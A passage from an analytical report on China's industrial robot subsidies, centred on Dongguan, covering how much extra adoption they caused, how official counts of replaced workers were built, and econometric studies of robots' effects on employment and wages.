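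A chapter of Ma's later *Thesis in macroeconomics and Chinese economy* (2025) adds to the doubt. It covers more than 1,000 city policies for electric vehicles and finds that purchase subsidies had little effect on patents, while innovation grants and public procurement had a large effect. Robots may be different because so many cities tied the purchase subsidy to local suppliers, or direct support for robot makers may have produced much of the increase in robotics patents.

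The results for ordinary manufacturers can also be explained in more than one way. Ma thinks the rise in large firms' assets plausibly includes robots, but assets also include buildings, stock and cash. Ma attributes the fall in new firms to companies with easy access to credit, which bought robots, cut their costs and left less room for newcomers. The fall was steepest in electronics, at 36.7 percent, but Lei's managers also saw that industry moving abroad, which would have affected the richest industrial cities first.

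Ma estimates the number of extra robots by simulation, using a model fitted to Chinese industry. In the model, a 20 percent subsidy raises demand for robots by 65 percent. If factories would have bought 100 robots without the subsidy, they buy 165 with it, and the government subsidizes all 165. So even with the large effect in this model, about 60 percent of the money goes to robots that factories would have bought anyway. With a subsidy of 8,000 dollars per robot, the government spends about 20,000 dollars for each additional robot, or half the robot's price.

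The same calculation can be applied roughly to Dongguan, where the city's budget covered about 6 percent of applicants' spending on automation. If applicants responded to price as strongly as the firms in Ma's model, a 6 percent discount would have raised purchases by about 15 percent, so roughly one purchase in eight would not have happened without the subsidy. This is a guess, but it illustrates how a subsidy can increase purchases and still account for only a small part of what a city reports.

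### Wages and taxes

The main rival explanation is that labour became expensive. Fan, Hu and Tang tested this in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*. They compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, which have similar economies but different minimum wages, and used customs records to identify firms that imported robots.

Between 2004 and 2007, the minimum wage made almost no difference to whether firms adopted robots. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting them by 0.11 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of 0.19 percent. Adoption was still very rare. Among 10,000 firms, about 19 would have adopted robots on average, and the higher minimum wage would have added about 11.

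Most of the pay at Dongguan's factories came from overtime, which employers usually calculate from a basic wage close to the minimum wage. So when the minimum goes up, the whole wage bill goes up with it.

Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, also found that minimum wages encouraged robot imports in data from 2001 to 2012. They found stronger effects in labour-intensive industries with routine work, whereas Fan and colleagues found stronger effects in industries that rely on skilled labour. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and others compared similar firms on either side of state borders and found that a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Minimum wage hikes and robots* (2026). The Chinese effect is larger, at about 58 percent, partly because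 few Chinese firms had robots to begin with.

This evidence, which critics of the subsidies favor, counts against the view that wages drove adoption and subsidies did nothing. A 10 percent wage rise shortens the time a robot takes to pay for itself as much as a 9 percent cut in its price, so a factory owner who responds to wages should also respond to a subsidy.

If labour costs rose by 20 percent a year, as Qu Suoling estimated, one year's rise shortened the payback period as much as a 17 percent subsidy, which was almost exactly the average rate. If wages rose by only 10 percent a year, the same reduction would take two years. An average subsidy may therefore have led factories to buy robots a year or two before rising wages would have justified the purchase. Wages kept rising after that, while the subsidy was a one-time payment that many owners couldn't count on.

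Taxes seem to have affected robot purchases too. In 2008 China merged its separate tax systems for domestic and foreign companies. The statutory rate for private domestic firms fell from 33 to 25 percent, while foreign firms, which had paid 15 to 24 percent in practice, lost their advantage. *减税与企业工业机器人应用* ("Tax Cuts and Firms' Use of Industrial Robots"; Liu, Zhao and Kou, 2025) compares robot imports by private domestic and foreign firms, using data on about 189,000 manufacturers between 2004 and 2012. The reform raised imports by private domestic firms by 0.0033 robots per firm, about 85 percent of the average of 0.0039.

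Liu, Zhao and Kou's explanation is that the tax cut made some workers more expensive compared with robots. Chinese companies can deduct certain wages, such as those of disabled employees, from taxable profit twice. An extra deduction of 100,000 yuan saves 33,000 yuan in tax at the old rate and 25,000 at the new one. But the extra deductions mostly cover special groups and research staff, and few of the assembly-line workers whom robots replaced would have belonged to either. Liu, Zhao and Kou also had no data on the deductions. The simpler explanation is that the tax cut left firms with more cash. A private firm with 10 million yuan of taxable profit kept up to 800,000 yuan more each year.

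The estimate is somewhat fragile. It fell from 0.0121 to 0.0033 with controls for industry, city and the firms' earlier characteristics. It also holds only if the two groups' trends after 2007 differed by no more than 0.4 times the largest gap before the reform. The global financial crisis came in the same year as the tax change and may have hurt foreign-owned exporters more, although the researchers report that their result held when they accounted for it.

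If the finding is right, public money can lead companies to buy robots. The tax cut was better for this than Dongguan's refund in at least one respect, because firms received it every year without applying and it did not depend on a city's budget.

All three Chinese studies end in 2012, before the replacement campaigns got going, so they explain why the boom began but not what drove it afterwards. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) covers later years with a survey of more than 2,000 manufacturers in five provinces, randomly sampled from a national business census. SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a Stanford summary of that research, lists wages, labour shortages, subsidies and the importance of car and electronics manufacturing as drivers, but does not show how many robots each accounts for.

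### Subsidies for technical upgrading

*技术改造补贴如何推动工业智能化发展？* ("How Do Technical-Upgrade Subsidies Advance Industrial Intelligence?", Wu and Shi, 2026) tracked publicly listed Chinese manufacturers from 2012 to 2022. It searched the notes to their accounts for grants related to technical upgrading, a broad category that includes automation. It concluded that the grants made companies more "intelligent" by easing their financing, drawing managers' attention to smart manufacturing and encouraging patents.

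Wu and Shi's outcome measure is an index with eight components. One is robot use, which they estimated from industry-wide figures, so they never observed a company buying a robot. Others are research spending, research staff and patents on intelligent technology. Three describe the company's city, such as its internet coverage and number of AI companies. Their definition of an upgrading grant includes money for research talent and innovation platforms, so a company could score higher simply by spending its grant as intended.

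The effect is also tiny. Wu and Shi report that the index rises by 0.38 when grants increase by 1 percent of a company's total assets, and they describe this as 0.38 standard deviations. But the index has a standard deviation of 3.28, so the effect is about 0.12 standard deviations. Grants in the sample averaged only 0.024 percent of assets, and the largest was 0.35 percent. At the average grant, the predicted gain is about 0.3 percent of one standard deviation, too small to notice in a factory. Their alternative estimate, meant to account for the possibility that advanced companies attract more grants, is four times larger and still very small.

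In the same study, financial constraints eased among growing companies but not among mature or declining ones, though the evidence is statistically weak. A subsidy could persuade a growing company that is short of cash to buy robots, but Dongguan's refund was least suited to helping that kind of company.

### What Dongguan's reviewers found

Governments in China also review their own spending, and Dongguan has published some of its results for 2023 and 2024. By then the original campaign was long over, and the city's industry bureau was running similar awards under the name of technical upgrading.

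In 2023 Guangdong province provided 462 million yuan for such awards in Dongguan, an average of about 5 million yuan for each of 93 companies. Recipients included the phone maker Vivo and local plants of the Japanese companies Kyocera and Taiyo Yuden, which could presumably have paid for new machines themselves. *东莞市工业和信息化局2023年度省级财政专项资金绩效评价审核报告* (2024), by the Shanghai consultancy 上海元方智库, confirmed that the companies had finished their projects by June 2022. The money arrived in March 2023, too late to help them buy the machines, though they may well have invested because they expected an award.

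The consultancy also checked whether the awards had encouraged more investment. Of the 93 companies, 30 increased their spending on upgrading in 2023, and the consultancy accepted this as evidence that the goal had been met. This is a strange result to count as success, since the other 63 evidently did not increase their spending. But this doesn't prove that the awards failed, because companies often spend less the year after finishing a big project.

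The targets were easy to meet. Officials wanted at least 960 firms to carry out upgrades, fewer than the 1,030 that had done so the year before, and 1,052 did. They wanted 1.54 billion yuan of investment in upgrades and reported 3.07 billion. The consultancy complained that several targets were too low to give any guidance, and it cut the bureau's self-assessed score from 92.15 to 83.91. It also found that reviews of some applications had not been rigorous enough. In a separate programme for large manufacturing investments, a second audit found errors in three companies' data.

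The Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology rated its own 2024 programmes in *2024年度市级财政支出绩效自评结果汇总表*, which includes comments from the finance officials who checked it. The bureau spent about 721 million yuan of a 1.2 billion yuan budget, or 60 percent, and the officials blamed the shortfall on policy changes. They found that checks on some awards had been lax, a problem the bureau had since corrected. They also called the bureau's targets rather conservative, although investment in technical upgrading came to 1.75 billion yuan against a target of 2 billion.

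The finance officials spot-checked 18 entries that the bureau had rated "excellent" and lowered every one to "good". The bureau also rated the fund for technical upgrading, the closest successor to the robot subsidy, "excellent", but the officials did not check that rating.

One of their comments, about a programme for company mergers, shows how these claims come about. The bureau reported that each yuan of public money had brought in 126 yuan from elsewhere. The only evidence it supplied was a notice that the city had paid a company, which does not show what the company would have done without the money.

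### Data that would isolate additional adoption

The wage and tax studies could rely on customs records because China imported nearly all its robots at the time. Liu, Zhao and Kou put Chinese brands' share of the domestic market at 8.7 percent in 2012. In 2025 it was 55 percent. Import data therefore exclude most of the robots that cities were trying to promote. A good study of the campaigns would need robot makers' sales records, showing which factory bought which machine and when, including factories that never applied for a subsidy.

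Researchers could then use the subsidy rules as a test. Dongguan's 2017 rules excluded projects below 5 million yuan. If the subsidy changed factories' decisions, unusually many projects should cost slightly more than 5 million yuan and unusually few slightly less. Some of that bunching would come from factories padding their invoices, but purchase records would help distinguish padding from extra machines.

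The top subsidy rate for a robot made in Dongguan also changed, falling from 15 to 10 percent in early 2017 and rising to 25 percent that December. If the subsidy influenced buyers, purchases of local robots should have fallen after the cut and risen after the increase. To rule out that factories were only switching brands, researchers would have to check that purchases of other robots did not fall by as much as purchases of local robots rose.

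Even comparing the date of each robot order with the date the city announced its subsidy would help, since a factory that ordered before the announcement cannot have done so because of the subsidy. Dongguan probably has the invoices for thousands of these projects, because auditors had to verify what each company spent.

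## Why official counts of replaced workers differ from measured job losses

Dongguan's payment procedure had auditors check how much a factory spent on machines but listed no similar check on how many workers the machines replaced. Yet the campaign's best-known number became the 200,000 workers that Xinhua reported as freed. Zhejiang's figure was 2 million workers supposedly replaced in two years.

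Figures like these show *reported replacement*, the number of workers that a government or firm says its machines have freed. *Measured displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or pay that researchers find by comparing workers, firms or cities with similar ones less affected by robots. An official can honestly report a replacement figure many times larger than the displacement a researcher would find in the same place.

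### Where the 200,000 and the 2 million came from

The figure of 200,000 workers is a total for subsidised projects. Xinhua named no source for it, but Huang attributes it to official city data and puts the number of projects at 2,698. That is an average of 74 workers per project, or 2.6 for each of the 76,000 machines.

Earlier, smaller versions of the tally described planned job cuts. In 2015 Shine reported that a programme worth 4.2 billion yuan "will help" local factories eliminate more than 30,000 jobs. BBC's *Foxconn replaces '60,000 factory workers with robots'* linked the same 4.2 billion yuan to 505 factories aiming to replace workers. In March 2016, Liu Yuqing, chief economist of Dongguan's economic bureau, told China Daily that the 1,032 companies applying for subsidies were expected to cut more than 71,000 workers.

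| Date of tally | Factories or projects | Workers | Average | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 505 factories | 30,000 | 59 | Planned |
| January 2016 | 1,032 applicants | 71,000 | 69 | Expected |
| January 2017 | 2,698 projects | 200,000 | 74 | Reported as done |

The 2015 and 2016 figures also imply almost the same investment per job replaced, about 140,000 yuan. This suggests that officials were adding up estimates from companies' subsidy applications, and applicants have little reason to estimate conservatively.

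By 2017, officials were reporting the planned replacements as results. Some of the plans had certainly been carried out, because Dongguan paid its refund only after a factory had bought the machines. But the reported average number of workers replaced per project hardly changed, even though the claimed productivity gain rose from 65 percent to 2.5-fold, which should have freed about 50 percent more workers from a line of the same size. Officials probably included some of the forecasts in the final total.

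The meaning then shifted as other writers repeated the number. Huang's "redundant" already went further than Xinhua's "freed", and a 2020 essay in Sixth Tone said that the number of workers in Dongguan had dropped by 200,000 in three years. Xinhua's wording is compatible with no job losses, because a factory can free 50 workers and give them all other jobs. Sixth Tone's claim is true only if other hiring in the city did not make up the difference.

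The same essay cites "media reports" for the claim that Zhejiang lost 2 million workers in two years, but it doesn't name an office, the years or the type of worker. The Dongguan figure beside it was already three years old, so the Zhejiang one may well date from the early campaign too. It most likely comes from a provincial tally of "saved" workers, added up project by project as in Dongguan, but this is a guess. Without a definition, the figure is weak evidence of job losses.

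### The same cut at three scales

Huang studied four Dongguan factories where automation cut the staff of a production line by 67 to 85 percent. Huang also cites a survey in which 299 Guangdong manufacturers that had upgraded their technology cut an average of 96 employees each, or 9.58 percent of their staff. Job losses from automation therefore look much larger when measured on a single production line than across a whole company.

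Official counts of replaced workers and measured job losses can differ even when they describe the same event. Suppose a factory of 1,000 people automates a packing line of 120 and cuts 80 percent of the line's jobs. Those 96 jobs are 9.6 percent of the factory's workforce.

A factory's overall percentage cut in staff equals the percentage cut on the automated line multiplied by the share of staff who worked on that line. If the surveyed firms made cuts in Huang's range, they would have reached 9.58 percent by automating lines that employed 11 to 14 percent of their staff. That share is believable for factories that had only begun to automate. Judging by the survey, the firms averaged about 1,000 employees, so the result may not apply to small workshops.

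A third denominator can be estimated from city government figures. Dongguan reported that its large industrial firms produced 271 billion yuan of value added (the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought) in 2015. Value added per worker was 80,000 yuan in 2013, and the target for 2016 was 110,000. If the 2015 figure was between these, the large firms employed 2.5 to 3.4 million people, and 200,000 would be 6 to 8 percent of them.

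The official total looks high next to the survey. Many of the city's firms had no funded project, so the share of jobs lost across the city should be well below the share lost at a typical automating firm. If firms with projects employed half the workers, they would have had to cut 12 to 16 percent of their staff to produce the official total. Some of the excess could be real, because a firm may have run several projects, but it fits the suspicion that the count included plans and other unreliable figures.

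### How 96 replaced workers can become 30 lost jobs

In a hypothetical case, the owner dismisses none of the 96 packers over the year. By December, 46 have moved to other lines in the factory and 50 have left. Of those who left, ten have filled vacancies at other Dongguan factories, ten work in the city's restaurants and shops, and 30 have gone home to other provinces.

| What someone counts | Result |
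|---|---|
| Cut on the packing line | 80% |
| Workers the factory reports as freed | 96 |
| Formal dismissals | 0 |
| Fall in the factory's payroll | 50 |
| Fall in the city's factory employment | 40 |
| Fall in the city's total employment | 30 |
| Rise in the city's unemployment | 0 |

Every row is correct, and a campaigner for or against robots could pick whichever suited them.

**Moves to other lines** account for the largest difference in this example. Huang found that firms usually upgraded step by step, which gave managers time to reassign workers and slow hiring. A few firms expanded production and kept all their workers, but that depended on their market. A car maker that keeps most of the profit can raise output more easily than the small supplier that makes its seat frames. After 2017, slowing growth and excess capacity threatened jobs even in the car industry.

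Reassignment also allows double counting. If the factory next automates the line that took in the 46 packers, it can report some of them as freed again, and a total that adds up the figures from each project will include them twice.

The count can also include posts that nobody ever held. If orders grow and the old packing line would have needed 30 more people, the owner can fairly claim that the robots saved the factory 126 workers, even though 30 of them were never hired as packers there. This is a sensible way to judge an investment, since wages not paid are money saved, but it doesn't measure how many people lost work.

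A company's count of replaced workers will also include people who left before the robots arrived if it compares its present workforce with the largest it ever had. The helmet factory's moulding department, for example, began to shrink under a hiring freeze in 2010, four years before Dongguan's campaign.

Firms can cut jobs without dismissing anyone by not replacing workers who leave, or by cutting overtime until workers quit. This is consistent with vice mayor He Yu's survey, in which only about one in five automating firms had laid anyone off. Huang's summary of the Guangdong survey describes firms as "firing" an average of 96 people each. If only a fifth of those firms had dismissed anyone, those that did would have had to fire an average of about 480 people each, which is hard to believe. The 96 most likely includes people who left on their own and whose jobs the firm then abolished.

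Employers had a financial reason to prefer resignations to dismissals. At the Japanese-owned car-seat plant in Guangzhou, managers asked some senior workers to resign in return for one month's pay per year of service plus one extra month. Most refused because they knew their contracts entitled them to two months' pay per year of service if the company dismissed them. A worker with ten years' service would have received 11 months' pay for resigning and 20 for being dismissed.

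As the same plant shrank, most of its new recruits were agency workers, temporary staff and student interns. Agency workers are legally on another company's payroll, so a factory that replaces regular staff with them can report a smaller workforce even if just as many people work there.

**Factory closures**, by contrast, cause job losses that no replacement tally includes. If the 500 to 4,000 factories that closed or left Dongguan in 2015 employed 100 people each, the city lost between 50,000 and 400,000 jobs, a range wide enough to obscure the effect of the whole replacement campaign. Some of those factories may have closed because a rival with robots undercut them, but the rival would report only the workers it had replaced in its own factory.

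**Migrants who go home** are the hardest to trace. The city no longer counts the 30 packers who left as employed, but it does not count them as unemployed either. If they find no work at home, their unemployment may be recorded in another province's statistics or not at all. A city with many migrant workers can therefore lose many factory jobs and still report low unemployment.

### What officials had reason to report

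Under its August 2014 plan, the Dongguan government made towns report their replacement projects and counted the results in the yearly assessment of each town's industrial investment. It put the city's inspection office in charge of following up and enlisted the local newspaper group and the city's broadcaster to publicise companies that had cut staff.

Town officials benefit from listing many projects, but not from checking whether the 74 workers on an application ever left. The factory owner who supplied that number has no incentive to report a low figure. The electronics managers in Lei's study had the same motive when they overstated what their robots could do to get benefits.

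The pressure to exaggerate the number of workers replaced was probably indirect. The 2014 plan set targets for projects, investment and output per worker, but not for workers replaced. Its assessment was based on investment, so the temptation to inflate figures would have been strongest for project counts and spending, which auditors could at least check against invoices.

The Dongguan government kept the arrangement in its February 2017 work plan, despite the softer language about intelligent manufacturing. Towns had to set their own goals and report progress regularly, and they would be assessed under a new scheme. Officials were to find and publicise successful cases.

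After the alarm of 2016, city officials also wanted to show many freed workers and few layoffs. The definitions let them report both without inventing data.

### Foxconn in Kunshan

*Rise of the robots*, Zuo's May 2016 report in the South China Morning Post, described how Kunshan was trying to remake its economy after a factory explosion killed 146 people in 2014. About 600 companies there were looking to cut staff. Xu Yulian, the head of publicity for the Kunshan region, said that one Foxconn factory had gone from 110,000 employees to 50,000 because of robots. This claim started the alarm over replaced workers, and within days the story was all over the world.

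Foxconn confirmed to the BBC that it was automating many tasks, but denied that this meant long-term job losses and said it expected to keep a large workforce in China. In the statement the BBC published, Foxconn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure for Kunshan.

Dan Panzica, a former Foxconn vice president turned industry analyst, thought there was "no way" the company had laid off 60,000 people, and he gave Motherboard several other explanations. Kunshan was one of the most expensive places in China to hire, and Foxconn regularly moved work and people between its sites. Many operators were temporary, including 17- and 18-year-olds who worked for a semester to earn money before returning to school. Foxconn's robots usually took over one routine task at a workstation where a person still loaded and unloaded the parts.

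Panzica was reasoning from past experience at Foxconn, without figures for Kunshan in 2016, so this is informed opinion. But spending figures also give reason to doubt the official's count. Zuo reported that 35 Taiwanese companies in Kunshan, including Foxconn, spent a total of 4 billion yuan on artificial intelligence in 2015. At Dongguan's 140,000 yuan per job, that would replace about 29,000 workers across all 35 companies, about half the number the official attributed to a single factory. Foxconn's workforce may have shrunk over several years, so earlier spending could account for some of the gap.

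According to ChinaFile, the later reports that blamed pay and dull factory work more than robots also found that Foxconn was still short of workers. ChinaFile also gave different numbers for a plant whose workforce fell from 11,000 to 5,000 in three years. That is the same percentage fall as from 110,000 to 50,000, so the smaller figures are probably missing a zero.

The Kunshan workforce seems to have shrunk a great deal, partly because of robots, but nobody has published a breakdown of the causes. This is the best-known example of mass replacement by robots in China, and it rests on one publicity official's explanation for the change in headcount.

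### Everwin in Dongguan

The Everwin story is better documented, so it is easier to see how it grew. In May 2015, the trade magazine Assembly's *Chinese Electronics Manufacturer to Build All-Robot Factory* (2015) reported that Everwin was building a plant with 1,000 robots and aimed to cut a workforce of 1,800 to about 200.

Ren Xiangsheng, an executive manager, told Shine the same year that the company now needed fewer than 200 workers to produce what had once taken more than 2,000. The company had already closed a dormitory, but only about 100 of the robot arms were in service, and workers were still installing and debugging the other 900.

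By August 2015 the numbers had changed. Forrest (2015), in *Chinese factory replaces 90% of humans with robots, production soars*, put the previous workforce at 650, with three people now monitoring each production line and others watching the computer control system. A year and a half later, the World Economic Forum's *This company replaced 90% of its workforce with machines. Here's what happened* (2017) presented the same story as the latest evidence. It reported 60 remaining employees, 60 robot arms and ten lines, and quoted the general manager's hope of cutting the workforce to 20.

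Three people on each of ten lines makes 30, which matches what China Daily's reporter saw in the polishing workshop. The other 30 presumably worked at the computers. The 650 figure probably covers one workshop and the 2,000 figure a larger part of the plant, so both cuts may have been real.

Under the plan for 1,000 robots, each arm would have replaced fewer than two workers. In the famous workshop, 60 arms supposedly replaced 590 workers, almost ten each, while the average for Dongguan's subsidised machines was 2.6. Running the robots around the clock explains some of the difference. If the 650 polishers had worked two shifts, only 325 would have been there at a time, and each arm would have done the work of about five people. That is still high for a robot arm, and conveyors, other equipment or a smaller volume of work may account for the rest.

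The claim that the *company* replaced 90 percent of its workforce is wrong. In a recruitment notice that September, Everwin Precision (2015) advertised its "unmanned" workshop but reported more than 16,000 employees in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Kunshan, so a cut of 590 jobs was under 4 percent of its staff. It also planned to visit at least eight universities to hire graduates.

Everwin went on hiring. Stock Analysis' *Shenzhen Everwin Precision Technology Employees* (2025) lists 24,298 employees at the end of 2020, and the 2026 version of the page lists 34,315 at the end of 2025, more than double the 2015 figure. These company-wide totals do not show whether the polishers kept their jobs. Everwin may have opened new plants and taken on new products, and it could have grown by hiring different people in a different city.

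### Zhejiang's census

A census avoids most of the problems with project tallies because it counts people at work rather than relying on owners' estimates of how many workers a machine saved. China's economic census collects employment figures from every registered company. *浙江省第四次经济普查报告书* (Zhejiang census office, 2020) compares the end of 2013 with the end of 2018, a period that covers most of the province's replacement drive.

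| Zhejiang employment (millions) | 2013 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial companies | 12.16 | 10.76 | −1.40 (−11.5%) |
| Large industrial firms | 7.21 | 6.61 | −0.60 (−8.3%) |
| Smaller industrial firms | 4.95 | 4.15 | −0.80 (−16%) |
| Services | 8.27 | 10.99 | +2.72 (+33%) |

The 2013 figures and the row for smaller firms were calculated by subtraction from the published changes and totals. Industrial employment fell by 1.4 million in five years from all causes, while the media figure was 2 million in two years. If the 2 million was a net loss of industrial jobs during this period, industrial employment must have grown by 600,000 in the other three years. It is much more likely that the 2 million was a gross count of work saved that included transfers and unfilled posts.

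The distribution of job losses by firm size also makes them harder to attribute to robots. More than half of the decline was at firms below the 20-million-yuan turnover threshold, which were the least able to afford automation. These firms may have lost orders to automated competitors, in which case robots eliminated jobs at factories that never bought any. Some small firms may also have grown past the threshold, so that their employees were counted under larger firms. The number of large firms rose by 1,980 over the period.

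The census office blamed the decline in Zhejiang's industry and construction jobs over those five years on the government's programme to close excess capacity, along with economic restructuring and upgrading. Upgrading would include automation, but the office gave no separate figure for it. Over the same period, the number of large industrial firms with foreign, Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan investors fell by 2,057, almost a third. Some had probably changed ownership or shrunk below the size threshold, and others had presumably closed or moved production elsewhere.

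China Daily, citing Dongguan's employment authorities, reported that the number of young and middle-aged workers in the city rose by 2.3 percent in 2015, when factories were supposedly freeing up tens of thousands of people. The tally could still be right, because new arrivals or growth in services could have made up for the factory losses. But the rise makes it hard to read the 200,000 as a fall in the number of people working in the city.

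Even two perfect censuses could not show how many workers robots replaced, because they would record only total employment on two dates, not who left, why, or what would have happened without the machines. A factory that automated and cut 300 jobs might otherwise have moved to Vietnam and cut all 1,000. Zhejiang's employment total would then be higher than it would have been without the robots, although the owner would truthfully report 300 workers replaced. Headcounts also miss workers who kept their jobs but lost their overtime, which in Dongguan could be more than half their pay. A packer who went home to Anhui lowers Zhejiang's total by one, whether the cause was a robot, a bankrupt owner or a better job near home.

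## What happened to workers and local employment

Economists have tried to estimate how many workers would have kept their jobs without robots, which Zhejiang's census could not show. Their studies of China disagree about whether robots raised or lowered employment. Nearly all of the studies cover all robots, subsidized or not, so they are only indirect evidence about the subsidies.

### How researchers estimate exposure

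The IFR counts robots by country and industry, but not by city. Researchers therefore estimate a city's robot exposure from its mix of industries, using a method that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed for the United States. For each industry, they divide the national number of robots by the industry's national workforce in a year before the boom, then multiply the result by the share of the city's workers who were in that industry. They add up the results for all industries to get the city's exposure.

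Song and Zuo (2022), in *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场？* ("How Do Industrial Robots Affect China's Labour Market?"), calculated that Chinese vehicle makers installed 3.6 robots per 1,000 workers in 2011 and 16.0 in 2015. Textile mills installed 0.002 per 1,000 workers in 2011 and 0.048 in 2015. If all other workers had jobs without robots, a city specialising in vehicles would therefore have installed far more robots per worker than one specialising in textiles.

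| | Vehicle city | Textile city |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in vehicles | 30% | 5% |
| Workers in textiles | 5% | 30% |
| Exposure in 2011 (robots per 1,000 workers) | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Exposure in 2015 | 4.80 | 0.81 |
| Rise | 3.71 | 0.63 |

Exposure rose by about 3.1 more robots per 1,000 workers in the vehicle city than in the textile city. If the share of people with jobs fell by 5 percentage points in the vehicle city and by 2 points in the textile city, a researcher would attribute the 3-point difference to the extra exposure. That is a drop of about one point for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

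No one has counted the robots in either city, so the calculation assumes that the local vehicle plants are as automated as vehicle plants elsewhere in China. It also cannot produce a national total, because comparing the cities leaves out any effect that robots had equally on both. The estimate would be the same whether or not robots also caused the textile city's 2-point fall.

Even the difference between the cities may have another cause. If Chinese car plants were short of workers, they could buy robots and leave jobs unfilled, and the robots would appear to have destroyed those jobs. A boom in car sales could make robots appear to have created jobs, because plants would add both robots and workers.

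Researchers deal with this by looking at how many robots the same industries use in other countries. A cheaper or better welding robot spreads in Germany as well as in China, but a labour shortage in Guangdong has little influence on German factories. They use the foreign figures, which economists call an instrument, to predict Chinese exposure to robots, and use only the predicted part to estimate the effect on jobs. The approach fails if something else affects the same industries in both places, such as a worldwide slump in car sales.

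### Workers followed from 2010 to 2016

*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, Economic Journal, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on individual workers. It uses the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey in which Peking University interviews the same households every two years. The study followed 7,098 people aged 16 to 59 who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010 until 2016. It based robot exposure on each city's industries in 2000 and used robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. Because it compared each person's outcomes across years, fixed traits such as upbringing cannot explain the results.

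The effects below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average city and one in the top sixth.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 81.1% | −5.4 points |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 9.4% | +4.3 points |
| Out of the labour force | 9.5% | +1.2 points |
| Hourly earnings | | −7.8% |
| Hours worked per month | 220 | +8.0% |
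| Annual earnings | | no clear change |

Employment fell by about 7 percent of its average. Nearly four-fifths of the people who lost work were still looking for it. Labour force participation fell by about 1 percent, but this estimate is less certain, since one that large would turn up about one time in nine even if robots had no effect.

People who kept working put in longer hours for about the same money. Under the estimated changes, someone who had worked 200 hours a month for 4,000 yuan would work 216 hours for about 3,980 yuan. Giuntella and colleagues think people worked more to make up for lower hourly pay. But they calculated hourly pay by dividing earnings by the hours people reported, so if workers in exposed cities overstated their hours, the data would show longer hours and lower hourly pay even if neither had changed. The earnings data also stop in 2014, because the 2016 survey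 did not collect them from most people who had stayed in the same job.

Longer hours are the opposite of what Huang described in Dongguan, where employers cut overtime until people quit. Both accounts could be right, since the average hours of the employed no longer include people who quit.

The losses fell mainly on people with little schooling. Employment dropped by 7.2 points among those with at most a middle school education, with no clear effect on those with at least three years of college. It dropped by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59 and by about 4 points among younger workers. Employment and hourly pay fell more for men than for women, while hours rose more for women.

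Younger workers responded by taking more courses. Among those aged 16 to 24, the share who had taken a technical or work-related course in the past year rose by 4.2 percentage points, more than doubling from an average of 3.4 percent. Workers over 45 did not train more. The survey counts certificates in accounting, driving and foreign languages as work-related training, so many of the younger workers may have been preparing to leave the factory.

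The share of people aged 45 to 59 who were out of the labour force rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the share who had retired early rose by only 0.4 points. Most of the older people who left the labour force had therefore not officially retired, and may have had no pension. The researchers define early retirement as retiring before 60 for men and before 50 for women.

Electronics influenced Giuntella and colleagues' estimates more than any other industry, and Lei's managers had seen electronics production moving to Vietnam. The results barely changed when the researchers left electronics out of the exposure measure, or when they accounted for each city's trade, foreign investment and foreign-owned production. The results were also similar when they based exposure on each city's industries in 1982, long before China had many robots.

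### Studies that find gains

Other economists have used similar methods and found that robots helped employment. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, studied the end of China's export boom, when growth in manufacturing exports fell from 30 percent in 2010 to −7 percent in 2016. (This is not the Ma who counted the subsidy policies.) They compared 296 cities to see whether those with more robots lost fewer jobs for the same loss of exports.

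The study measured robots using customs records of imports rather than estimating them from each city's industries. Given an export loss of average size, a city at the 75th percentile for robots had employment 0.16 percentage points higher, or about half a percent more jobs, than a city at the 25th percentile, which had no robots. Tax records show that firms in cities with more robots increased their sales within China, while their exports did no better than other firms', which suggests that domestic sales supported the extra jobs.

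Something is wrong with the robot numbers, though. By Ma and colleagues' figures, a quarter of the cities had at least 1.7 robots per 1,000 working-age people by 2010. If those cities held a quarter of China's roughly one billion working-age people, they had over 400,000 robots, but the whole country installed only about 15,000 that year. The customs categories may include a lot of other equipment, or the units may be wrong. A simple mistake in the units would not change the 0.16 points.

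Domestic gains may also have come at the expense of other Chinese firms. If a factory in a city with many robots wins a domestic order from a factory in a city with few, both the jobs saved in the first city and the jobs lost in the second appear in the comparison as evidence that robots protect employment.

Lin and Li (2023), in *国内外工业机器人应用对制造业就业的影响分析* ("The Effect of Domestic and Foreign Industrial Robots on Manufacturing Employment"), studied 277 cities from 2005 to 2015. They reported that one more robot per 1,000 manufacturing workers raised manufacturing's share of the local workforce by 0.0137 percentage points. In a city with a workforce of one million, 200,000 of them in manufacturing, 200 more robots would mean 137 more factory jobs.

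That is a believable number, but Lin and Li defined the share as a fraction, so the estimate may mean 1.37 points. In that case, the same 200 robots would correspond to 13,700 jobs, or almost 70 each. The robots would be unlikely to have caused such a large increase. More likely, robots and jobs would both have gone to places that were booming anyway.

The share of people working outside manufacturing, farming and mining fell by 0.0140, almost exactly as much as manufacturing's share rose. So robots, or whatever came with them, seem to have moved people into factories without much change in total employment. The manufacturing gain was clear only in eastern China and among university graduates, a group the city campaigns were not designed for.

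Lin and Li also found that robots abroad affected Chinese jobs. When foreign factories automate, they expand and buy more Chinese parts, which adds jobs in China, but they also make more finished goods at home, which removes Chinese jobs. This is a problem for Giuntella and colleagues, whose instrument relies on European robots mattering to Chinese workers only as a sign of which industries are automating. All six countries whose robots Lin and Li studied are among the nine in that instrument. Giuntella and colleagues' results held up after they accounted for each city's total imports and exports, which reduces the concern but does not fully remove it.

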